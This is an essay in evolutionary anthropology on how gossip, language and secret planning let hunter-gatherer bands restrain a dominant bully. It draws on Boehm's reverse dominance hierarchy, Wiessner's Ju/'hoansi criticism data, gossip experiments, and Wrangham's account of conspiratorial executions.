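# Gossip, Language and Secret Planning as Conditions for Restraining a Stronger Individual

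## How weaker individuals can restrain a stronger one, and where talk comes in

Among most primates that live in groups, a few strong individuals take food and mates first, and the rest give way to them. In small nomadic bands of hunter-gatherers, by contrast, the adult men treat one another as equals, and nobody obeys a leader who starts giving orders. Several anthropologists have argued that band members enforce this equality by combining against anyone who tries to dominate them, and that they can combine because they can talk. Talking lets them discuss what a bully has done, find out whether others mind, and agree on what to do about him, sometimes where he cannot hear.

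A hypothetical camp of thirty people has seven grown hunters. One of them can beat any other in a fight, and he has begun to take advantage of this. He helps himself to the best meat, threatens a neighbour over the neighbour's wife, and tells people when to move camp. Any three of the other hunters could pin him to the ground, but he confronts them one at a time, and each has good reason to back down. The camp's problem is how to get the six other hunters, who each back down when alone, to oppose him together.

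In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) surveyed the ethnographic record for attempts to dominate small societies and found that the bully is nearly always a man. Women take a full part in judging, mocking and shunning such men. Boehm is writing about the band, though, not the household, where husbands often dominate their wives.

### The ordinary hierarchy and the reversed one

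Biologists call the usual primate arrangement a dominance hierarchy. *The centennial of the pecking order* traces the idea to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who at age ten began recording which hens in a yard pecked which. He found that he could rank the whole flock, from hens that could peck all the others down to hens that took pecks from everyone, and he published the observations in 1922. In the modern sense, a dominance hierarchy exists when one animal in each pair regularly threatens and the other regularly yields, and these pairwise relations add up to a ranking.

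The weaker of two animals often does better to yield. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, explain why with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource and each either fights for all of it or behaves peacefully. A fighter that meets a peaceful opponent takes everything unharmed, while two fighters risk injury. Suppose a meal is worth 1 and losing a fight is worth −3. An animal that expects to win one fight in four gets, on average, 0.25 − 2.25 = −2 from fighting, and 0 from walking away.

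The calculation changes when several men act together. If four men together expect to win nine times in ten, and each values an end to the bullying at 1, each can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from joining in. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) builds its model on the same contrast: when every conflict is one against one, a few of the strongest individuals get most of the resources, but alliances can overcome them.

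Boehm, who also watched wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, describes a strict ranking among the males there, with the alpha at the top and each male outranking all those below him. The alpha at the time, a small male called Goblin, could take almost anything he wanted and intimidated the others by charging about in noisy displays, but he could not make anyone join a hunt or a patrol. In Boehm's terms, he was far more a bully than a ruler. The camp of thirty has to deal with this kind of bullying, in which someone takes things and forces people by threat.

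Chimpanzees also form coalitions (two or more individuals acting together against another), and pairs of males often unseat an alpha. One of the pair then takes his place, so the rest of the group still lives under a bully. Restraint requires more than replacing the alpha. Zeng and colleagues report that theorists define a leveling coalition as one that reduces the advantages of rank without changing the rank order. The strongest man in a camp may remain the strongest, and even the most admired hunter, but he benefits less from it.

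Boehm calls a group that keeps this up a reverse dominance hierarchy. He pictures the pyramid of power upside down, with the ordinary members jointly dominating anyone who tries to dominate them. He keeps the word "hierarchy" because he thinks people are still inclined to dominate. Somebody is always likely to try, so the others have to stay watchful. When they are too frightened to act, the band returns to the ordinary kind of hierarchy until they deal with the person dominating them. Erdal and Whiten also think the weaker members have to do the resisting, but they criticized the term, arguing that bands still have leaders and that resistance from below weakens hierarchy among foragers without reversing it.

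### The ladder of sanctions

Leveling covers any sanction, from ridicule to killing, that stops one member of a group from rising above the rest. Boehm searched scores of accounts of foragers and found a few dozen usable reports of leveling. He admits this is too few for statistics, and he looked for the richer accounts instead of drawing a sample. The sanctions he found range from moderate through strong to what he calls ultimate.

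Criticism, ridicule and disobedience are the more moderate methods. The !Kung of the Kalahari may address a man who acts self-important as "Big Chief". When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found him amusing. When the Arapaho of North America lost respect for one leader, they let him keep his title but ignored his orders.

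Stronger measures put distance between the group and the offender. People may ostracise him, sometimes only through cold silence, or they may expel him, depose him if he is a leader, or simply leave. The Aranda in Australia sent an older man away for several weeks after he had tried to take over other men's ritual rights. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. The most extreme measure is killing, which Boehm reports from the Arctic and elsewhere in North America, from Australia and from Africa. The group often leaves the killing to one of the offender's own kinsmen so that his relatives won't seek revenge.

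A band does not have to escalate its sanctions one step at a time. Mild sanctions are enough most of the time, partly because everybody knows that harsher ones can follow. But mild sanctions may be the riskiest to use against a very frightening man, such as a repeat killer or a shaman who people believe can kill by sorcery, because the first person to criticise him openly may be risking his own life. A band may then tolerate such a man for a long time and eventually kill him, with few other sanctions in between.

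### Four tasks in making a coalition

To impose any sanction, the camp's members have to notice the pattern of bullying, learn that others resent it too, agree on a target and a plan, and act together before the target can defeat them one by one.

A bully's behavior can be hard to notice because foragers scatter during the day to find food, and a careful bully can choose people who are alone. One man loses some meat and another gets a threat on the path to the waterhole, and each incident might be a private quarrel. The pattern appears only when somebody puts the incidents together, so the victims need a way to describe them to people who weren't there. Linguists use the term "displacement" for the capacity to communicate about what is absent, past or future. Much of this communication is gossip, meaning evaluative talk about a person who is not taking part in the conversation.

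Suppose all six of the other men know what he has been doing. Each may still think he is the only one who minds enough to act. People who are afraid of a man laugh at his jokes, so anyone judging by how they behave around him will conclude that they like him well enough. The six therefore have to learn how the others feel about him as well as what he has done. Their resentment may also have to become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and so on.

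Men who resent the strongest man may still side with him rather than with one another. In the analysis in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, a strong ally adds more strength to a coalition but also takes a larger share of what it wins. Suppose three men have fighting strengths of 5, 4 and 3 and divide their winnings in proportion to strength. If the weakest man is sure to win beside either of the others, he does better with the middle man (3/7 of the prize, about 43 percent) than with the strongest (3/8, about 38 percent). Theorists call that pairing of the two weaker men a revolutionary coalition. But if the two of them would win only seven times in ten, his expected share falls to 30 percent, and he does better siding with the strongest man. To agree on a target, the members of a coalition must therefore rule out other alliances, and they still have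 to choose a sanction, a time, and who does what.

The last task concerns timing. Between the first complaint and the joint action, the coalition's members only intend to act together, and each is still as weak as before. If the stronger man learns of the plan during this time, he can act against the likely members one by one before they combine, which is called pre-emption. He can also use the warning to gather supporters of his own.

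In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, the biological anthropologist Wrangham (2019) gives a similar list for planned executions. The planners have to convey whom they want to kill and why, find out whether a partner feels the same way, and arrange a time and place to meet. A killing requires all four tasks in full, but milder sanctions require less. When one man mocks the bully at the fire and everybody laughs, the laughter both shows their resentment and punishes him, with hardly any planning.

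### The argument, step by step

Put together, the case for talk as a condition of restraint runs as follows.

1. In a fight between two, the strongest member of a group beats any other, and he will use this advantage to dominate them unless something stops him.
2. Several weaker members who act together can stop him, at a cost that each of them is willing to bear.
3. They act together only if they have noticed the pattern of his bullying, learned that others resent it too, agreed on a target and a plan, and moved before he could pick them off.
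4. Talk is what lets them carry out these tasks.
5. For the most dangerous sanctions at least, some of the talk has to take place out of his hearing, because a man with a warning can strike first or gather allies.
6. Groups whose members can talk to one another, and can do so in private, are therefore able to hold down their strongest member.
7. The converse: a strong individual who can block any one of the four tasks can stay unchecked, however many people resent him.

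The seventh step is a contrapositive and depends almost entirely on the third. If all four tasks are necessary for restraining the stronger individual, blocking any one of them is enough to prevent restraint. But blocking talk blocks a task only if the weaker members have no other way of doing it, such as watching each other's faces or following a custom that already sets when to act.

"Unchecked" also has to mean unchecked by a coalition, because individuals can restrain a dominant individual on their own. Zeng and colleagues point out that subordinates who supply something the dominant individual needs can withhold it, and people who have somewhere else to go can leave. For example, a hunter can move his family to join his wife's relatives in another band without consulting anyone, and the bully loses the hunter's contribution.

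Whether lethal weapons did more than words to help weaker people restrain strong men is a separate dispute. So is how equal foragers are, since even a band that punishes bullies may have members who get their way more often than others.

### Necessary, helpful, private

Writers on this subject tend not to distinguish three claims about talk: that weaker members of a group need it to restrain a bully, that it makes restraining him easier, and that it has to be private.

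Wrangham calls language-based conspiracy a "vital prerequisite" for controlling a would-be despot in a mobile hunter-gatherer society. In a later paper, *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), he uses "targeted conspiratorial killing" to mean a coalition's planned killing of a chosen group member, and argues that the ability to conspire lets the killers act at little risk to themselves. His claim is mainly about killing and does not automatically extend to ridicule or desertion, though he doubts that lesser punishments would do much without the threat of death.

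Boehm is more cautious. He allows that a full language might not have been absolutely necessary to keep alpha males down, but holds that some means of communicating with displacement would have made it much easier. This second claim, that talk helps, is much harder to refute than the first, that talk is necessary. One well-documented group that restrained its bullies without talk would refute the first claim but not the second.

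How much privacy a coalition needs depends on the sanction it uses. Ridicule works only if the target hears it, while an ambush requires private coordination, which here means agreeing on a joint action without the target learning of it in time to respond. The secret may need to last only an evening. Gossip falls somewhere in between. Boehm describes it as stealthy, and adds that everyone in a band knows it goes on and that anyone may be its subject. That knowledge is itself a reason to behave, so gossip may restrain a bully who hears none of it.

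How a strong man can escape restraint also depends on which of the three claims is true. If the others cannot restrain him without talk, he is safe once he has silenced them. If talk only helps, silencing them delays them and makes their task harder. If they need privacy, he can protect himself by listening to them, without silencing anyone.

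## Gossip: telling others what a bully did in their absence

Boehm bases his argument for language on the way foragers scatter during the day, which lets a bully pick on them one at a time. In the "Communication Capacity" section of *Hierarchy in the Forest*, he reasons that once the victims can tell the others what happened, the whole band soon hears of it and sees the pattern.

This requires displacement, a term he borrows from the linguist Charles Hockett. Displacement also lets people who hear a victim's story discuss whether a man who takes meat this year will be giving orders next year. They can then pass the story on to people who never spoke to her. Over time, such stories become oral tradition, so people who have never lived under a bully still know how their grandparents dealt with one. Once people have a term for a selfish bully, they can also apply it to a man whose separate acts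 might each look excusable.

### Passion and Pom

Boehm contrasts this with the chimpanzees of Gombe, where an adult female called Passion and her grown daughter Pom hunted other mothers' infants and ate them as they would any prey. By his count, they may have killed nearly a dozen. They could not have done this if the mother resisted fiercely and a high-ranking male was nearby, but chimpanzee mothers often forage alone. Some of the mothers enlisted males' support long after an attack, but the males behaved as though they had no idea what was going on, and Boehm thinks they probably had none.

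Boehm also describes an episode he knows from videotape. The alpha male Goblin rejoined a small party in which another male had recently bothered a female. She screamed and gestured, turning back and forth between Goblin and her opponent, and Boehm thinks Goblin understood that she had some earlier grievance. She could show Goblin whom she was angry with because the other male was there, but she could not tell him what that male had done, and no third animal could confirm it.

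The story of Passion and Pom illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. It covers one series of attacks in one community, and the males' ignorance is inferred from their behaviour. They may have understood more than they showed and had little reason to step in. Even on Boehm's reading, the episode shows only that potential protectors stayed uninformed. It doesn't show whether they would have acted if they had known, or whether [animals without language can restrain a bully they can all see](#).

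Boehm concedes that full language might not have been absolutely necessary, which fits this narrower reading. His argument depends on displacement, and a protolanguage, a simpler forerunner of speech, could have supplied some of it. A few words and gestures that conveyed "he took my meat yesterday" might have been enough. Boehm follows the linguist Philip Lieberman in placing fully modern speech at about 100,000 years ago, but if a protolanguage was enough, people could have begun to hold down alpha males earlier, several hundred thousand years ago.

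Boehm also criticizes the best-known theory of gossip, which Robin Dunbar presented in a 1996 book. Dunbar argued that people maintain their alliances by chatting, much as monkeys do by grooming one another's fur. Boehm accepts that this may be right, but he finds it curious that Dunbar wrote a whole book on gossip and said so little about how it spreads news of wrongdoing, beyond a brief mention of cheaters.

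Stanford University (2024) describes a study in which a few hundred Americans wore recording devices and spent an average of 52 minutes a day talking about people who were not there. Both theories predict plenty of talk, so the amount of gossip doesn't help to decide between them. They differ on its content, because people who only wanted to keep up a friendship could talk about almost anything.

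### What the Ju/'hoansi criticised

The best counts come from the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, also known as the !Kung. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations from her field notes of 1974 and 1996–97. During set blocks of three or four hours, she noted every conversation with more than three people present, trivial or serious. She excluded blocks when people were drunk. The sample is not random, and one offence could set off several conversations, so the percentages are best read as descriptions of these camps.

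Criticism appeared in 171 of the conversations and praise in only 22. Only one person was praised for generosity. Wiessner explains that praise is awkward among people who insist on equality, since it raises one person above others or implies a debt.

This amount of criticism supports Boehm's emphasis on deviance, although most of it had little to do with bullies. The most common complaint was neglect of relatives. Of the 235 issues that drew criticism, 29 concerned "big-shot" behaviour and 27 concerned trouble-making, which included both aggression and malicious gossip. So perhaps a quarter of the issues involved something like domination.

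Wiessner counts three or more people criticising jointly as a coalition. Coalitions took up all 29 cases of big-shot behaviour, while individuals handled most complaints about neglected relatives by themselves. People treated one man's self-importance as a concern for the whole group, much as Boehm's theory would predict.

The Ju/'hoansi also criticised influential people, whom they call "strong", about twice as often as average members of the camp, often to their faces. "Strong" here means persuasive, productive or skilled at healing and music, rather than able to win a fight. Most strong people took mockery with good humour, and some even got drunk or played the fool to show that they were still one of the group.

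The coalitions were loose. On average 7.2 adults were present when a coalition criticised someone, but everybody present joined in on only 43 of 128 occasions. Those who didn't sat quietly or talked about something else. Some held back out of loyalty or disagreement, and others so that the offender would have enough support to stay in camp. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for refusing to take part.

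### Criticism within earshot

Two men in the study kept acting like big shots. Others first joked about their behavior, and when that failed, criticized them harshly over the following days. They refused to share meat with one of the men, who left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other man slaughtered one of his few cows and shared out the meat. Wiessner gives what looks like a second account of the second man's case, in which a respected cattle owner listened to the accusations in silence, then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, and killed it.

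Both men must have had a good idea of what people thought of them. In 69 percent of cases of criticism, the offender was present or within earshot. In another 21 percent, close relatives were there, and it was clear that word would reach him. Sometimes a single loud complaint at night could be heard at every hearth in the camp. Criticism addressed directly to the offender isn't gossip in the sense used here.

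These figures are strong evidence that leveling talk need not be private, since the Ju/'hoansi usually wanted the offender to hear it.

Private talk appears in the remaining 10 percent of cases, about 17 in all, in which the offender was absent and the critics were building a coalition to punish him later. Such talk was probably more common than this, because Wiessner sampled only conversations with more than three people present. She mentions, for instance, that men stayed out of open disputes over meat and let women complain. In private, the men suggested that they would give the offender nothing from their next kill.

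Gossip could help the critics even when it leaked to its target. In 1974 the leader of one group had withdrawn with it to its summer territory and signalled that visitors were unwelcome. Relatives with claims to the same land began to organise against the group. The group heard about this, came back briefly and invited others to join them. The leak helped the relatives because they wanted access to the land, but a similar leak would have ruined an ambush.

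### How often criticism changed anything

Wiessner followed most episodes of group punishment for at least a year. The table gives her outcomes for all 171 cases.

| Outcome | One critic (43 cases) | Coalition (128 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Offender heard, no visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Group opinion rallied against the offender | 0 | 44 |
| Offender considered or took corrective action | 4 | 18 |
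| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 |
| Offender defended himself or herself | 6 | 2 |
| Others refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |

Offenders showed no visible response in 30 percent of cases when a coalition criticised them, compared with 63 percent when the critic was alone. They rarely corrected their behaviour visibly in either case, doing so in 22 of 171 cases overall. Wiessner estimates that about a third of the offenders who showed no response changed their behaviour anyway, which would add another 22 cases and bring the total to roughly a quarter.

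In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner (2020) wrote that Ju/'hoan gossip had brought limited change in behaviour, perhaps because competition and jealousy had prompted about 30 percent of the gossip. Her 2005 paper put pure jealousy at only 6 percent, but the later figure also includes competition, which may explain some of the difference. Singh and Garfield (2022), who studied penalties among the Mentawai of Indonesia, also read her evidence as showing that verbal sanctions had limited effect.

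Such talk could have a large effect even if it reformed few of its targets, because the counts leave out everyone who behaved well to avoid it. In 2005 Wiessner herself credited punishment with keeping the Ju/'hoansi equal despite their tendency to show off. Her notes cannot show how they would have behaved without criticism.

Talk could also restrain a man without removing him. In the late 1990s one village tried to depose an ageing leader whom people accused of keeping things for himself, especially of secretly consuming tea and sugar. Each time his standing was about to reach a new low, he regained his influence by killing a large animal and sharing the meat, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could depose him.

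Gossip had limits against violent men. Wiessner reports that homicide among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol spread, while offenders faced few consequences. She argues that punishing them had become too risky. People in such small communities presumably knew who the killers were, but they lacked a safe way to act on that knowledge.

### Gossip in experiments

An experimenter, unlike a fieldworker, can compare the same people with and without gossip. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) did this in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, with 216 people in nine sessions of 24. The participants played a public-goods game, in which each person chooses between keeping money and paying it into a common fund.

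Participants played in groups of four. Each started a round with 10 points, worth 2.5 cents each, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group paid in and divided it equally. A player got back only half of each point they paid in, so they always earned more by keeping their points, whatever the others did. If all four paid in everything, each finished with 20 points, but a player who kept all 10 while the other three paid in everything finished with 10 + 60/4 = 25.

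Each person played three versions of the game, with six rounds in each and new partners every round. In the basic version, they learned what their partners had paid in. In the gossip version, they could also send a note about one partner to the people that partner would meet next. In the last version, the readers of these notes could vote to exclude someone from the coming round, and two votes were enough.

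People contributed an average of 17.5 out of a possible 60 points in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. They used more than four-fifths of their chances to gossip, and wrote mostly about those who had contributed less than the rest of their group. Part of the effect came from anticipation, since the averages were already 4.9, 6.0 and 6.8 points out of 10 in the first round, before anyone could have received a note.

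Even with gossip, however, contributions fell from round to round, as they did in the basic game, and they rose only when people could exclude someone. Among the Ju/'hoansi, similarly, criticism came with the threat of losing a share of the meat. Nobody played a version with exclusion but no notes, in which players would have seen what their own partners did but known nothing about strangers. The experiment therefore can't show how much exclusion would have achieved by itself.

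The game had no bullies, although a Stanford University press release (2014) described gossip and ostracism as tools groups use to reform bullies. A player who kept his points was no stronger than anyone else and could not threaten the person who wrote the note.

Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, came closer to the case of a bully by comparing dominant leaders, who rely on intimidation and control, with leaders whom people follow for their skill. They ran three studies with 1,246 participants in total. In the first, a role-play, 352 students in 58 groups voted on a leader's plan for a company merger. Leaders who had scored higher on a measure of dominance drew more votes against the plan, but the researchers did not measure gossip.

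In the second study, 400 online workers expected to do a task under a leader called Anton, who would decide their bonuses. Half read a note in which he threatened to throw people off the project for poor work, and half read a friendlier one. A group could replace Anton only if all three workers opposed him, and if they failed, he would see who had tried. Workers who read the threatening note were keener to message the others privately (3.9 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale) and much keener to replace him (4.25 against 2.0).

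Their messages were milder than one would expect from these numbers. On a scale from −1 for negative gossip to +1 for positive, messages about the threatening leader averaged −0.09, against +0.38 for the friendly one. The other workers did not exist, and the researchers sent back prepared replies before asking for the final decision. With the threatening leader, one of the replies complained about his attitude, and reading it may have caused some of the extra opposition.

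In the third study, 247 real pairs had five minutes to talk in an online chat room that the leader could not see. They could accept the leader, reject him, leave the group or send him a message. To remove him, both had to choose rejection. Of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, 27 removed him, compared with none of the 118 pairs with a leader known for his skill. Of those 27 pairs, 22 had explicitly agreed in the chat to reject him.

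Ronay and colleagues concluded from their second and third studies that gossip partly explains why people oppose dominant leaders. In their statistical model, a dominant leader loses trust, people who distrust him gossip more negatively, and those who gossip more negatively are more likely to oppose him. But they randomly assigned only the leader's style, so people may have gossiped more negatively because they had already decided to get rid of him. Everyone also had a chance to communicate, so the studies do not test whether a coalition could have formed without talk.

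I read the third study as modest support for the claim that talk helps.

Of the 129 pairs with a dominant leader, 102 failed to remove him, even with a private channel and only one other person to persuade.

### Why listeners should believe a complaint

So far we have treated complaints as information, but a complaint is easy to make. A man who says that the strong hunter stole his meat may be lying because he wants the hunter's place at the waterhole. If listeners could never tell true complaints from false ones, they would have to ignore them all, and a bully would be as safe among people who can talk as Passion was among chimpanzees.

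Listeners can guard against false complaints by comparing accounts. A bully who catches people alone has several victims, even if nobody else witnessed any of the incidents. Suppose one complaint in five is false, and liars don't consult one another. The chance that three separate complaints are all false is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. If the three complainers are brothers who agreed on a story beforehand, the chance may be close to 20 percent. Listeners therefore need to know who has been talking to whom, and people in a camp of thirty usually know this.

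*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* tested this kind of cross-checking in an experiment. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each of two people gains by cheating although both do better if neither cheats, and they could gossip about one another. Their gossip broadly reflected how their partners had behaved, as they spoke worse of those who had cheated them than of those who had cooperated. But they also disparaged their rivals. When competition was low, the chance to cross-check reduced this so much that the researchers detected no dishonesty about rivals, but the benefit disappeared when competition was high.

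Listeners can also consider what the speaker stands to gain. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, analyse gossip in terms of fitness interdependence, meaning how far one individual's success depends on another's. A woman has good reason to warn her sister truthfully about a violent man, because she will suffer too if her sister is harmed. A man who is competing with the accused for the same woman has much less reason to be accurate.

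This may be why experiments differ on how selfish gossip is. *Nasty and Noble Notes* points out that the studies finding the most selfish gossip tend to put gossipers in situations where they can profit from what they say. People in camps are often in such situations, but they also depend on one another for food and care.

The Ju/'hoansi did some of this filtering openly. Jealousy over possessions sometimes led people to make false accusations of greed or big-shot behaviour. According to Wiessner, others criticised every such complaint in return and eventually told the complainer to be quiet. People who criticised too often or too harshly got a reputation for being angry and sharp. People who made false complaints therefore risked criticism and a bad reputation, at least when listeners knew who they were.

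Speakers can make themselves hard to blame for a lie by hiding its source. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* discusses phrases such as "people say" that do this. It cites a study in several languages in which people were more likely to present information as second-hand when it was false, and did so even more when they were competing for something scarce. A listener should therefore ask who saw the theft. But an honest victim of a dangerous man has just as much reason to say "people say", so a true complaint will sound more like a false one when the bully is more frightening.

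Peters and Fonseca (2020) conclude in *Truth, Lies and Gossip* that gossip can still serve its reputational functions when it contains lies, and that lies may even help. For example, a victim who says that a hunter stole a whole leg of antelope, when he stole only half, still warns the camp about a thief.

People may also fail to pass complaints on, so Boehm's claim that the entire band quickly learns what a bully did looks too confident. *Silence Is Golden. Six Reasons Inhibiting the Spread of Third-Party Gossip* gives the example of two colleagues on probation. Either may learn that a third is failing with a client and keep quiet to take over the work. A forager who knows something damaging about the strongest hunter might likewise save it for a private bargain. Ju/'hoansi also told Wiessner that they hesitated to join complaints between relatives because they did not know the hearts of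 the people involved. A bully who picks on his own kin may benefit from that reluctance.

### When the bully has allies

Both the weak and the strong can use gossip. McAndrew and colleagues, in *Who Do We Tell and Whom Do We Tell On?*, note that people use it to keep dominant group members in check and to damage their rivals. Among the Ju/'hoansi, "strong" people started criticism about twice as often as others did, and also received more of it.

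In *Competitive gossip*, Hess and Hagen (2021) present a theory they call informational warfare, in which allies make a person better at gossip. Collecting damaging facts about someone is difficult because people hide their misdeeds and the meaning of a single fact may not be obvious. A coalition has more people to gather the facts, work out what they mean, and spread them.

To test part of the theory, the researchers asked 600 online participants to imagine competing with a colleague for a promotion or with a cousin for a valuable painting. Participants rated how likely they would be to pass on various statements about the rival. They were told that all the statements were true, so they were choosing which true information to share. They were more willing to spread negative gossip when the prize was more valuable or scarcer, and less willing when the rival had an ally. In a second study,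 of 74 members of a California sorority, having allies was associated with expecting gossip to do more harm to an opponent's reputation.

Both studies asked people what they would do or expect in situations with imaginary rivals. Still, Hess and Hagen's results suggest that a bully with friends has a double advantage, because people hesitate to speak against him and his own accusations spread further. If two of the other six hunters are his brothers, a victim has to consider who is at the fire before she speaks, since the camp may otherwise hear by morning that she is a liar.

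Among the Ju/'hoansi, a critic's parents, children and full siblings made up 10 percent of the people in the village but 19 percent of those who joined in the criticism. Having close kin was therefore a moderate advantage, but Wiessner found that most of the people who joined in were distant relatives or unrelated. A man with several brothers would start with more supporters than a man with none, but he would still need other people to take his side.

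Some groups might willingly tolerate a bully. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* argues that groups tolerate dominant people more when they compete with other groups, because such people can then be useful. A camp that fears its neighbours may discuss the strongest hunter at length, agree on what he has done, and still decide to put up with him.

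## Planning a killing in secret

People can know what a violent man has done and still be too frightened to punish him, as the Ju/'hoansi often were when homicide increased in the 1990s. Wrangham argues that weaker men overcame this fear by planning to kill a violent man when he could not fight back, and that they needed language to do so. He thinks these killings made humans a calmer species over some 300,000 years.

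### How a plan changes the odds

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to provocation, as when a man lashes out at someone who insulted him. Proactive aggression is planned and has a goal, as in an ambush. According to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, the two involve different brain mechanisms, so evolution could weaken one without weakening the other.

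A strong fighter keeps his position by reactive aggression, hitting back hard at anyone who challenges him, so an open challenge gives him the kind of fight he is best at. Attackers who choose their moment can catch him asleep, or alone on a path where several of them are waiting. For example, an attacker might value his life at 20 times the benefit of ending the bullying. If that benefit counts as 1, an open fight that he has a 25% chance of winning and a 10% chance of dying in has an expected value of 0.25 − 2 = −1.75. An ambush that has a 95% chance of working and a 1% chance of killing him has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75.

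Planners also have to agree on a victim. Wrangham points out that chimpanzees can attack a neighbouring group without discussing it, since every raider treats every outsider as an enemy. Inside a group, nobody can assume who will side with whom, so the six other hunters in the camp of thirty would have to complete all four tasks of forming a coalition before they could attack. Wrangham thinks only a sophisticated form of language allows this.

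If bands regularly kill men who respond to every challenge with violence, such men leave fewer children and their temperament becomes rarer. The killers' own aggression is proactive and puts them at little risk, so it can persist. This would explain why people are very good at planned killing yet come to blows far less often than chimpanzees or bonobos do, between a hundred and a thousand times less often by one estimate that Wrangham cites.

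Real bullies may show both reactive and proactive aggression. A man who waits until his victims are alone is also planning, so a band that killed him would be selecting against some proactive aggression too. On the theory that Wrangham adopts from Boehm, a coalition that could kill the strongest man could also kill anyone else, including people with a reputation for selfishness or for bringing bad luck, so its killings would affect much more than hot tempers.

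### Two killings among the !Kung

The anthropologist Richard Lee collected accounts of executions among the !Kung, the same people whose criticism Wiessner recorded. Boehm quotes two of these accounts at length.

A man named /Twi had killed three people. Lee writes that the community, in "a rare move of unanimity", ambushed him in full daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows into him, and after he died the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Boehm thinks this protected everybody, because a relative who wanted revenge would have had no particular person to blame.

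An ambush suggests that people had talked beforehand without /Twi's knowledge. But elsewhere in the book Boehm mentions an unnamed !Kung killer whose execution, also in broad daylight, was "impromptu" and so inefficient that others became casualties. If this is the same event, as seems probable, the plan may have been little more than a general willingness to join in once somebody started. The stabbing of the body, which spread the responsibility most widely, needed no secrecy.

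The killing of Gau followed a brawl over a marriage. A man called Debe wanted to marry a woman whom another man, Bo, claimed as his second wife. In the fighting, Gau and his son fatally wounded Debe's father. Debe later told an older man, also named Debe, that he was going to kill Bo for starting it all. The older man argued for killing Gau instead. He said Bo was only a youngster, but Gau owned a waterhole, as Debe's father had, so killing Gau would mean each side had lost an owner.

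One evening the older Debe walked into Gau's camp and, without a word, shot him with three arrows. Gau's people made no move to protect him until Debe had also raised a spear, and Gau soon died.

The two Debes used language much as Wrangham says planners must. They named a victim and gave reasons, and one talked the other out of a different target. But the account mentions only these two, and the older man then attacked openly and alone. He said he wanted to even the score between two sides, which is closer to a feud than to leveling.

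Boehm suspects that Gau's own people wanted to be rid of him, since he had already killed three men in an earlier feud, and calls his death "perhaps" a socially sanctioned execution. They may have agreed beforehand to let it happen, but they may also have been surprised, or each may have sat still because the others did. Lee's informant describes no discussion among them, so the case is good evidence that two men planned the killing but weak evidence that the community conspired in it.

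### Why the killer is often a relative

Wrangham describes a more typical forager execution, in which the group chooses a killer in advance, usually a kinsman of the victim, and the killer attacks from ambush. Boehm reports this pattern from the Arctic, where entire bands conspired against men who had killed repeatedly.

A kinsman who kills the strong man is safer from revenge than an unrelated hunter would be, because the people with a duty to avenge the death are the killer's closest family.

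The killer also needs protection from the rest of the band. Foragers treat killing within the band as a serious offence, and a man who has killed a neighbour may seem dangerous himself. Wrangham argues that without the community's agreement, others may decide to kill the executioner too. The killer therefore needs to know in advance that they will regard the killing as something he did for them.

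Talk that protects the killer may matter more than help with the attack itself. Boehm cites the anthropologist James Woodburn's observation that any Hadza hunter has weapons good enough to kill a man he fears at little risk, from ambush or while the man sleeps. A hunter can do this alone, but he can't make sure by himself that he will be safe the following week. Some of the talk that protects him can come after the killing, since Wrangham includes cases in which a man kills a disliked person on his own responsibility and the community then approves.

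Wider agreement makes the executioner safer afterwards but the plan harder to keep secret, because more people might warn the victim. If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of giving the plan away, a plan shared by six people leaks about 26 percent of the time, and one shared by twenty about 64 percent. Recruiting the victim's relatives should increase the risk further, because they have the most reason to warn him.

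The Iliaura of Australia handed over a man who was quarrelsome and "strong in magic" to a vengeance party from another people, the Arunta. Boehm explains that in such arrangements, the group lets its enemies know that nobody will retaliate if they take revenge on this one man. The executioners are outsiders who already have a grievance, so nobody in the victim's band has to strike him.

Such reports are weak evidence of how often bands made secret plans. Boehm says that many of the accounts of executions in his survey come from oral tradition and that no ethnographer saw the events. The reports usually imply a collective decision without describing one. People also have a reason to remember an execution as unanimous, since unanimity makes it legitimate. Their stories are probably better evidence of what they thought a proper execution required than of who knew about the plan beforehand.

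### From executions to skulls

Nobody can count the executions of 300,000 years ago, so Wrangham looks for their effects in fossils. He starts with domesticated mammals, which tend to differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. Many have smaller bodies and teeth, shorter faces, and less difference between the sexes. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome.

The best-known evidence about the cause of the domestication syndrome comes from a breeding experiment on silver foxes in Russia. In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) describe how researchers repeatedly put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how frightened or aggressive the fox was. The researchers bred one line from the tamest animals, selecting only for behaviour, and reported drooping ears, shorter jaws and patchy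 coats within a few generations. Wrangham infers that selection against reactive aggression can produce the other traits as by-products.

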